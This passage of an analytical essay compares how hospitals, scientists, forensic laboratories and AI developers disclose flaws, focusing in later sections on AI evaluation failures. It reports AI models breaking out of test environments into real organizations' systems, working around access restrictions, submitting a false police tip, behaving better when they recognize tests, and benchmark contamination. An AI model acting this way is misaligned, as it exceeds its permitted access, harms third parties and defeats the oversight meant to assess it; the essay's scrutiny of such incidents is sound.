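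LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz (2023), in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims*, dispute nearly all of this. They reanalyzed the published tables, mainly for one academic medical center. Before the program began, three of six measures were already following significantly different trends at this center than at the comparison hospitals, so the comparison hospitals were a poor guide to what would have happened without the program.

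Their second objection was that the study had inferred an effect from a significant improvement at the participating center and no significant change at the comparison hospitals. A change that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. The trend in defense costs, for example, also improved at the comparison hospitals, by almost half as much as at the center. When LeCraw and colleagues tested the difference between the two groups directly, none of the six measures showed a significant improvement.

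The third objection is the most relevant to what it costs to admit a flaw. The study mainly covered cost trends, with little analysis of a jump in costs when the program started. LeCraw and colleagues estimated that compensation costs at the center immediately tripled relative to the comparison hospitals and stayed at least twice as high as they would otherwise have been. If that is right, a hospital that starts disclosing may face a large bill early on and wait years for savings that may never come, which would be unattractive to a manager with a short time horizon.

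*Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023), by members of the original team, called the critics' approach inappropriate and said it produced inaccurate output. According to the critics' response, *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), the team members also said they had not intended a causal analysis. The critics had to make assumptions about the underlying data because they had no access to it, and the hospitals' data agreement prevents other outsiders from settling the matter. The safest reading is that the Massachusetts study neither confirms nor refutes the savings in Michigan.

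The dispute also shows how an organization handled a reported flaw. According to LeCraw and colleagues, two reviewers for *Health Affairs*, which had published the study, agreed with their criticism, but the journal offered only to print it as a brief letter alongside a rebuttal. The critics declined. They say a senior editor told them the journal didn't publish replications because its readers weren't interested. This is the critics' account, but the journal had an obvious interest in keeping the correction small.

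LeCraw herself supports disclosure programs. In her study of a five-hospital system in Tennessee, legal claims fell by 66 percent and defense costs by 51 percent, according to *Hospitals cut liability costs when staff apologizes for medical errors, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The doctors there were not hospital employees and bought their own insurance, so savings may not depend on Michigan's unusual arrangements.

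Other results suggest that offering money matters. Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5 percent of the events in such programs led to claims or lawsuits, and that the median payment was $75,000. In a New York program that AHRQ evaluated, 20 of 125 cases, or 16 percent, led to a claim or lawsuit. Substandard care had caused the harm in 11 of those 20, but the hospital had offered compensation in only three. The numbers are small, but it makes sense that an injured patient who gets an admission of fault and no offer would call a lawyer.

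Legal protection for apologies has had mixed results. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review, cites a study in which malpractice payments were 13 percent lower in states where courts can't use a doctor's apology as evidence. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found no such benefit for surgeons, and doctors who did not regularly perform surgery were more likely to be sued under these laws. A law that protects only the apology may encourage doctors to tell patients about an error without giving those patients a reason not to sue.

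### Scientists who corrected themselves

A scientist who retracts a paper usually owes nobody compensation, so the harm is mainly to their reputation. In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), Lu, Jin and colleagues measured this harm by counting how often other researchers cited the scientist's earlier papers, which the retraction did not directly affect. They matched each earlier paper with similar papers by scientists who had no retractions and compared their citations over time.

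After a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 percent a year relative to the matched papers. The loss extended to work published up to a decade before. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. Using matched papers is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because a general decline in a field's citations would affect the matched papers too.

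Matching doesn't make self-reported retractions comparable to the others, though. People who report themselves have usually made an honest mistake, while those who invented data have good reason to keep quiet. Readers may therefore have forgiven mistakes and punished fraud, regardless of who reported them. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) found some support for this in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, a study of retractions in the life sciences. Citations to the scientists' earlier work fell by about 10 percent on average, and eminent scientists lost more than others only when the retraction involved misconduct. The retraction studies therefore give an honest laboratory some reason to expect forgiveness, but they don't show that a fraudulent one could earn it by confessing.

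### One patient and 24,000 cases

Admitting the kinds of errors in the hospital and retraction studies creates much less work than admitting a flaw in a forensic method. A hospital that has injured a patient knows who the patient is, and can investigate one file and make one offer. By January 2016, Texas laboratories and prosecutors were looking for cases affected by outdated methods of interpreting DNA, often in mixtures from several people. According to Prison Legal News, prosecutors identified about 24,000 cases involving DNA evidence for review in Harris County alone. At the $20,000 per case assumed in the cost model, reopening all of them would cost $480 million. Most would probably need much less than a full reopening, but even spending an hour reading each case would take one person more than ten years.

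Texas nevertheless began that review, which is the best evidence here that institutions can disclose a very large flaw in a method. The state had a commission to coordinate the work, so no laboratory had to announce the problem alone. The laboratories also shared the flaw, which made it harder to blame any one of them. An organization has neither advantage if it is the only one using a defective method.

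Laboratories in Texas can also suffer when they admit flaws or have them exposed. Austin Monitor's *The implosion of Austin's crime lab* (2017) describes how a few concerns over an audit in 2016 led within a year to the permanent closure of the police laboratory that tested the city's DNA evidence and the dismissal of nearly all its staff. Outsiders raised the concerns, so the laboratory was not punished for coming forward. But a director elsewhere could conclude from the case either that it is safer to report problems before an auditor finds them or that it is safer to show auditors as little as possible.

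There is some evidence that openness costs hospitals money too. Pennsylvania passed a law in 2002 to improve the disclosure of medical errors. *Breaking the Silence* cites a study of the law which found that malpractice claims settled for much more when the hospital had disclosed the error. Claims per hospital admission did not change. Hospitals may have disclosed the worst injuries most often, in which case disclosure would not have caused the larger settlements.

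A hospital's error is also more likely to be discovered than a laboratory's. A patient who wakes up from surgery with an injury knows that something went wrong, and can hire a lawyer and demand the records. A hospital that stays silent therefore runs a considerable risk of being found out, and may save money by disclosing the error first. A driver who pleads guilty after a false blood alcohol reading may never suspect the laboratory, so Michigan's savings are a poor guide to what a laboratory would gain by admitting a flaw.

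## How AI laboratories have handled flaws in their own evaluations

Some flaws in AI evaluations are much easier to find than a false blood alcohol reading. When a laboratory reports a score on a public benchmark, any programmer can download the questions and look for mistakes. But when it privately tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, outsiders see only what it publishes. No inquiry like the one into the Post Office has examined these companies' emails, so most of the evidence about their conduct comes from their own reports, which cover what went wrong more fully than when staff first knew about it.

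### What depends on a laboratory's tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Its thresholds cover, among other things, AI that could automate AI research or help develop new biological weapons. The company publishes a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests that the company ran before release to meet the policy's commitments. It was also the company's first card to include a detailed alignment assessment to check for misalignment, meaning harmful behavior that the developers did not intend.

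The risk reports rely on these tests. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe is low partly because the alignment assessment suggests that severe and widespread misalignment is unlikely. A flaw in the assessment could therefore affect both the decision to release a model and the risk rating that outsiders read months later.

The consequences of a result also depend on how the company words its threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the August report, Anthropic's models may give such people significant help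 but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic listed the change openly, but a reader who learns only that the models are below the threshold could easily miss it.

Some of the tests behind these judgments, including Anthropic's clearest tests of automated research, have also saturated, meaning that models score so close to the top that the tests no longer register improvement. Other measures give different impressions of the same model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) compared two results for Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. On the company's general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the company's next-highest model, a lead he puts at about a month of progress. On a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored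 50.3 percent. He suspects that the index understates what Model 2 can do.

### The platforms missing from a risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), its first under the policy, rated as very low the risk that the company's models would help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Such a rating rests partly on Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block a model's answers when they detect help with biological weapons.

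Anthropic pays contractors to help improve its models by talking to them and judging their answers. The Next Web reported that from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with safety classifiers, until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that the contractors used. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors did not screen well enough to keep out someone who wanted to make a weapon.

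A setting intended for internal use caused the failure by switching off both the blocking and the logging. The failure therefore left no trace in the records that reviewers normally checked, and anyone searching for it later had to go back to the raw transcripts. The February report could not have caught the problem because it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface."

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from very low to low. It had also used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed on the platforms during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which Anthropic's own teams had produced 757. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts.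 They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the purpose of a handful of conversations could have been either harmless or harmful.

This search was remarkably wide compared with that of the FBI's task force, which took eight years to get scientists to review 312 cases. Its weak point is that it relied on a model to find the dangerous conversations. Staff can count the false alarms by reading the transcripts the model flagged, but those transcripts can't show them how many dangerous conversations it missed. To estimate that, they would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed, or plant some dangerous ones as a blind test, much as the Houston laboratory does with blood samples.

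Anthropic published the corrected rating on August 14, six months after the first report. It had closed the gap in April, presumably because staff had found it, so for up to four months people may have relied on a rating that the company had reason to doubt. The company may have needed that time to search the transcripts, and the August report was the next one due, but it could have added a short warning to the February report in the meantime.

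Nothing published about this case suggests that anyone hid the flaw, and Anthropic's correction went further than it had to. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, and could have left the old rating alone for that reason, as organizations often do when they decide for themselves that a flaw doesn't matter. Instead, it revised the rating and wrote that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us."

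Many of the people who had read the original rating may not have seen the correction. It was in the fourth section of a 186-page document, and most news coverage led with a different change, an increase in Anthropic's misalignment rating from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the increase came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. This was a new rating for the current period, not a correction of the February one, and the company said its arguments probably still supported "very low." *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, distinguished the two changes and called the retroactive one "quiet."

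### Who checks the risk reports

Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, code and chat channels, and asked it whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports." A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may do well on it without being any safer. Claude Mythos 5 also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment.

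Anthropic published the report with the criticisms included, called them fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. Readers therefore know that a weakness exists but have little idea of its size. A company's own model is also an odd choice of auditor, as the review acknowledged, though it had the advantage of access to the records.

The outside human reviewers had less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for the nonprofit evaluator METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, and relied on the August report alone. METR had seen some nonpublic material when it reviewed a different section of the February report, on the risk from AI that automates research. That review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section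 in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating of very low. By August, two of the February ratings had therefore been called into question, this one because METR found the argument inadequate and the other because Anthropic had overlooked part of its own system.

### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

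The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on October 7, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). In a statement quoted by Fortune, the department said technology companies had to do whatever was needed to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. In other cases, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It left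 out the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

The order of the search may explain much of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests. It then looked for equally serious incidents in other tests that could reach the internet, found none, and turned to milder cases. Looking for the worst cases first is sensible, and the Justice Department's task force failed to do this for prisoners on death row. But the 81 days include both the time before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip and the time from then until someone called the police, and only the delay after someone noticed would be a failure to disclose.

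Rijo also points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or a rate. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether the four kinds of misbehavior were alarmingly common or could be rare accidents. The Massachusetts judge who saw few of the failed breath-test worksheets had a similar problem. But Anthropic was under no court order to hand over its records, and it said it would report new cases as its review continued.

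The flaw here was in the test environment, which let a model submit forms on real websites. It did not necessarily make any score wrong, and the people it affected had never relied on the evaluation. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behavior. This protects outsiders but may make the tests less like ordinary use of the model.

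### A coding benchmark and its replacement

OpenAI took a flawed benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, out of use in February 2026. The benchmark contains 500 problems taken from real reports of bugs and missing features in open-source software. A model receives a report and the code as it was before programmers addressed the report, and has to write a change. It passes if its change makes a set of hidden tests succeed without breaking anything that already worked.

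OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified after finding that the original SWE-bench, from 2023, rejected some correct answers. It asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) explains why the benchmark mattered to OpenAI. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorted models into risk levels, and a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key component of the "Medium" level for autonomy.

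A year and a half later, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts at each. At least six engineers reviewed every problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that 59.4 percent of them had serious defects. Some tests required details missing from the problem description, such as a specific name for a new function, so a model could fix the bug and still fail. Others checked for features that belonged to a different request.

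The 59.4 percent applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the benchmark, though the 362 problems outside the audit may also contain defects. If all 82 were impossible to solve, a model could not legitimately score above 83.6 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 percent.

In the audit, OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the test material. The problems and their solutions are public, and all the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, or 6.2 percent of the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning referred to release notes that described a detail missing from the problem. The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months.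 Memory could account for a gain of that size, but OpenAI did not work out how much of the rise it explained.

The two defects push scores in opposite directions. Unfair tests make a model look less capable, which is dangerous if a low score lets a company release it with fewer safeguards. Contamination makes a model look more capable, which mainly misleads customers. Nobody can correct the old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount without knowing the size of each effect for each model.

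OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, while warning that it was imperfect, and then audited that benchmark too. Models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had jumped from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. In separate reviews of those, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken public tasks at about 30 percent and retracted the recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

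In the second post, OpenAI wrote that such results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. But neither post identified a past decision that had relied on the faulty scores or described a search for one. OpenAI's decisions may still have been sound, since the company used other measures too and a model's risk level may not have depended on a few points, but outsiders can't tell. OpenAI corrected the evaluation thoroughly and in public, but even a willing company would struggle to trace the consequences without a list of the decisions that used the evaluation.

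OpenAI's openness about this flaw is what we would expect if organizations bury flaws to protect their reputations and avoid reopening past decisions. Every developer that reported the scores shared the embarrassment, and no one could make OpenAI reopen an old release or pay compensation. OpenAI may also have acted out of scientific conscience, but because it had little to lose by admitting this flaw, the case can't show how it would handle one that would be more damaging to admit.

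### The Llama 4 that people could not download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch text, which the programmer Willison reproduced, cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. Under the usual formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their comparisons.

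Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard score came from a different model than the one it released. The launch text mentioned "an experimental chat version," and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. But as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, nothing told visitors that the freely available model might perform differently. The headline is harsher than the article, which says that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. When The Verge asked Meta about it, the company replied somewhat evasively that it experiments with different versions.

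LMArena was more direct, saying in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) on April 8 that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to add the released model and changed its rules. A customized model can win votes with long, neatly formatted answers that people like at first sight. When the site adjusted for style, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder. A user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found the released version in 32nd place.

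Meta knew from the start which version it had entered, whereas the Anthropic and OpenAI cases involved discoveries inside the company. The "experimental" label makes it less likely that Meta planned to deceive anyone, but developers choosing a model from the leaderboard also needed to know that the ranked version was unavailable. The correction took only days because outsiders could run the released model. If Meta had kept the weights private, people could still have complained about the difference, but LMArena would have needed Meta's cooperation to measure it.

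### Tests that models recognize

Some evaluations remain in use after their flaws are widely known. One such flaw is that an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. In an experiment on harmful behavior in simulated companies, Anthropic had Claude first judge whether the scenario was a test or real. Claude behaved worse in the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real.

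A hypothetical example shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it takes to be tests, and that it recognizes 80 percent of tests. The laboratory would measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent. If the laboratory discarded every transcript in which the model mentions being tested, but the model mentioned only half the tests it recognized, the measured rate would be (0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) / 0.6, or 4 percent, still less than half the 10 percent rate in real use. Repeating the test would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

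Anthropic has disclosed this problem. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses whether the model recognizes tests and how realistic they are, as part of the argument that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment. The August risk report lists as a limitation that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe," but treats the problem as only a partial weakness in the assessment.

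Mowshowitz disagrees with that last step. He thinks a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested could undermine the assessments quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerous. A harmless model behaves well whether or not it recognizes the test, but a dangerous one has the most reason to behave well when it does, so the test is weakest for the models it is meant to detect. This is a strong argument against giving good test behavior much weight on its own.

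Anthropic bases its case on test behavior, its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and monitoring of how its staff use Claude. The monitoring is the most useful for addressing the risk that models recognize tests, because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to think it is being tested. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic did not notice its models' unintended internet access during the cybersecurity tests until it reviewed old transcripts, so he doubts that it would notice other problems in time.

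A laboratory that publishes this limitation has done what disclosure requires, but someone still has to act on it. The FBI's 1985 symposium documented the limits of hair comparison, yet examiners kept overstating their findings for years. A risk rating can similarly mislead if people repeat only the rating from a report. The comparison is not entirely fair to the laboratories, because the FBI could have stopped using hair evidence, whereas a company that dropped every test a model might recognize would have very little evidence left for assessing the model.

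### How far the forensic record applies

The AI cases surfaced sooner than most of the forensic ones, but the comparison is less favorable than it looks.

| Case | Starting point | Correction | Delay | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February risk report | February 2026 | August 2026 | 6 months | Anthropic |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | October 7, 2026 | 81 days | Anthropic |
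| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | OpenAI |
| Llama 4 on LMArena | April 2025 | April 2025 | Days | Users of the site |

In three of the four cases, the laboratory itself reported the flaw, whereas in Massachusetts, Illinois and Queensland, outsiders forced disclosure. But self-reported cases are no more representative than scandals, because they leave out flaws that the companies kept quiet or never noticed.

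AI laboratories can repeat much of their work, which is the best reason to expect more from them. OpenAI could give a model 64 attempts at each problem, while a single DNA test may use up a swab. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts of 133 million exchanges, but the Colorado laboratory had deleted files that investigators later needed. Only the work a computer does is easy to repeat, though. Each of 138 problems needed review by six engineers, for a total of at least 828 reviews. To rerun an old test, a laboratory also has to keep the old model and test environment.

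Outsiders can also check a public benchmark, which makes the AI laboratory less of a monopoly in Koppl's sense. But published questions can end up in training data. OpenAI wants more benchmarks that experts write in private, which would reduce this contamination but leave fewer people able to spot a bad question. Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons have to stay partly secret anyway, because good questions could themselves help someone make one. The evaluations that matter most to safety are therefore closer to crime laboratory tests that nobody repeats.

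When a company releases a model's weights, a mistake in evaluating that model is harder to undo than most wrongful convictions. A court can release a prisoner, though it can't restore the years spent in prison. If a test had missed a dangerous ability in an open-weight model like Llama 4, Meta could have taken down its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it.

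For models that stay on a company's servers, rapid change has the opposite effect. By the time Anthropic corrected its February rating, it had newer and stronger models, so the correction probably changed nothing about the models originally rated. A laboratory could use this as an excuse never to re-examine old evaluations. But the August correction concerned the contractors' platforms, which any new model would also have passed through, so a flaw there would affect later models as well as the one on which someone first noticed it.

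The largest difference is that people who rely on an AI evaluation usually cannot demand the records. In Massachusetts, a judge ordered the breath-testing office to produce every worksheet, and defendants could call its scientists as witnesses. A hospital that bought an AI model based on its system card has no comparable right unless its contract provides one. Members of Congress have tried asking for records. In a letter of August 10, 2026, they told Anthropic that it had not released the relevant logs of its cybersecurity incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The company answered two weeks later. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they listed what they still wanted to know, including which models and types of evaluation the company's review had covered and whether anyone had warned it beforehand.

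A letter from lawmakers can't compel an answer the way a subpoena can. Anthropic published a transcript from one of the incidents so that others could study it, but the company chose which transcript to release. It may have had good reasons for leaving the lawmakers' other questions unanswered, such as protecting the businesses involved or not yet knowing the answers. The lawmakers also asked about earlier warnings. In the forensic cases, the answer to that kind of question showed whether people had concealed a flaw or hadn't known about it, and it usually came from documents that someone had the power to demand.

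The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards, although Anthropic said it had disclosed the failures partly to prompt other developers to check for similar gaps. The rivals' silence is weak evidence of whether they had such gaps. Some may never have looked, and others may have found a problem and kept it to themselves. But a company that checked its contractors' platforms and found the safeguards working would also have had nothing to announce.

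## Outside evaluators and shared test environments

An outside evaluator has no model to sell, so it should find it easier than the developer to report bad news about one. But outside evaluators also publish results that other people rely on, and those results can be flawed. They need things that only the developer can give them, too. Outside evaluation may remove the incentive to bury flaws or just move it to another organization, depending on what the evaluator would lose by reporting them.

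### What evaluators need from the companies they test

Some evaluators avoid taking developers' money. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they measure a model's use. It tested DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download, without any company's involvement, but it tested models like GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 in partnership with their developers. Evaluators can't download models like these, so they have reason to stay on good terms with the developers.

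The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body and doesn't need AI companies' money. But it tests models with some of their safety filters switched off, which it can do only as long as the developers trust it.

Access also gives an evaluator information that other outsiders lack. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that the public version leaves out. According to an updated version of METR's review, Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. An evaluator who has read such material can notice when a public statement is less informative than it could be.

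*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was literally true, but it concealed how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. METR could point this out because it had read the private report. Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence.

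Friendships with a company's staff also make a harsh report about the company more unpleasant to write, even for an honest evaluator. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

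### One supplier and three developers

The company Irregular builds environments in which AI laboratories test their models' hacking skills. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, a model has to break into simulated computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In 2026 it emerged that a misconfiguration had left Irregular's environment connected to the public internet, and that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had entered the systems of real organizations.

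The discovery began with a different incident, which OpenAI disclosed on July 21. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In a talk reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, said staff realized this only when Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it.

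The news prompted Anthropic to search its own old tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search on July 23, found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the three affected organizations. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on July 30.

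Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on August 4 and said Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other laboratories. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular, according to ThreatCluster's *Israeli Startup Irregular Linked to AI Model Breaches*. The Next Web (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to August 6.

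According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, CNBC linked Irregular to the cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* overstated Irregular's role by tracing every incident revealed by then to its environment. OpenAI had said the Hugging Face breach was separate, and UK AISI had reported an incident in tests it ran itself.

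| Incident | In Irregular's environment? | Who noticed it | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | No | Hugging Face | July 21 |
| Anthropic models at three organizations | Yes | Anthropic | July 30 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models in UK AISI's tests | No | UK AISI | Early August |
| OpenAI model on a real website | Yes | Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta model at an unnamed outside service | Yes | Irregular | August 6 |
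| An earlier Anthropic model, in January | Yes | Anthropic | September |

According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the open connection before Anthropic's search in July. If so, nobody had buried the flaw until then. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and wrote that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. As with the unanswered letter about DNA kits in Los Angeles, each side may have thought the other was checking. One supplier's mistake affected three competitors that couldn't see each other's tests. But because they shared a supplier, one customer's search alerted the other two.

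### What Irregular would not say

Irregular was much less open with the public than with its customers. When a reporter asked whether any companies besides those already named had the problem, a spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and Irregular could not "go into further details," according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues," but would not clarify whether that meant misconfigurations or undisclosed incidents. Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer, so outsiders had an obvious reason to ask about Google too.

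An unfinished investigation is a good reason to withhold a final count, but a weaker reason to withhold a provisional one. Anthropic had published its own count a week after it started looking. Irregular may also have owed its customers confidentiality, although it did not give that as a reason.

Later in August, Irregular published what it called key findings, which still gave no total and referred to "several" and "a handful" of cases. It argued that the incidents already public came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were therefore "not materially separate." But Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular may have meant that the incidents shared one technical fault, but each of the three organizations broken into would still need a warning. Irregular's argument resembles the FBI's letters about bullet lead, which also made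 the number of affected cases look small by describing the flaw narrowly.

Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had breached a customer's systems. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward said this was probably true but could mislead, because the victims were not customers. He also objected that the findings contained no dates, no names of people responsible for the fixes and nothing an outsider could check. Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests securely but gave no publication date.

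This behavior makes sense for a supplier. Irregular has good reason to warn its customers quickly because they can take their business elsewhere, but the organizations that the models broke into are not its customers. Similarly, the ISO standard requires crime laboratories to tell the customer about faulty work, but not the defendant. The law adds little pressure. *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* (Mercer, 2026) notes that no law requires an AI laboratory to conduct a look-back review like Anthropic's. A California law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, but whether the laboratory or the supplier owes more to the victims remains unsettled.

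### Anthropic's search of 141,006 old runs

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Reading all the transcripts by hand would have taken far too long, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them. The three incidents came from six runs, or about one in 23,500.

The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an independent investigation. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Preparing for the outside review helped Anthropic discover that the first search was incomplete before METR had read anything.

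Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are a weak test of the method. A search that missed 30 percent of such incidents would still have a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of finding all four. Planted examples, like the Houston laboratory's blind samples, would test it better.

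Anthropic also corrected its interpretation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude's written reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have claimed so much based on what Claude said it believed. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had acted recklessly. For about six weeks, readers had a more comforting explanation than the evidence supported. Anthropic had labeled the first account provisional and said it wanted to disclose quickly. That seems reasonable, since the affected organizations needed a warning more than an explanation of Claude's reasoning.

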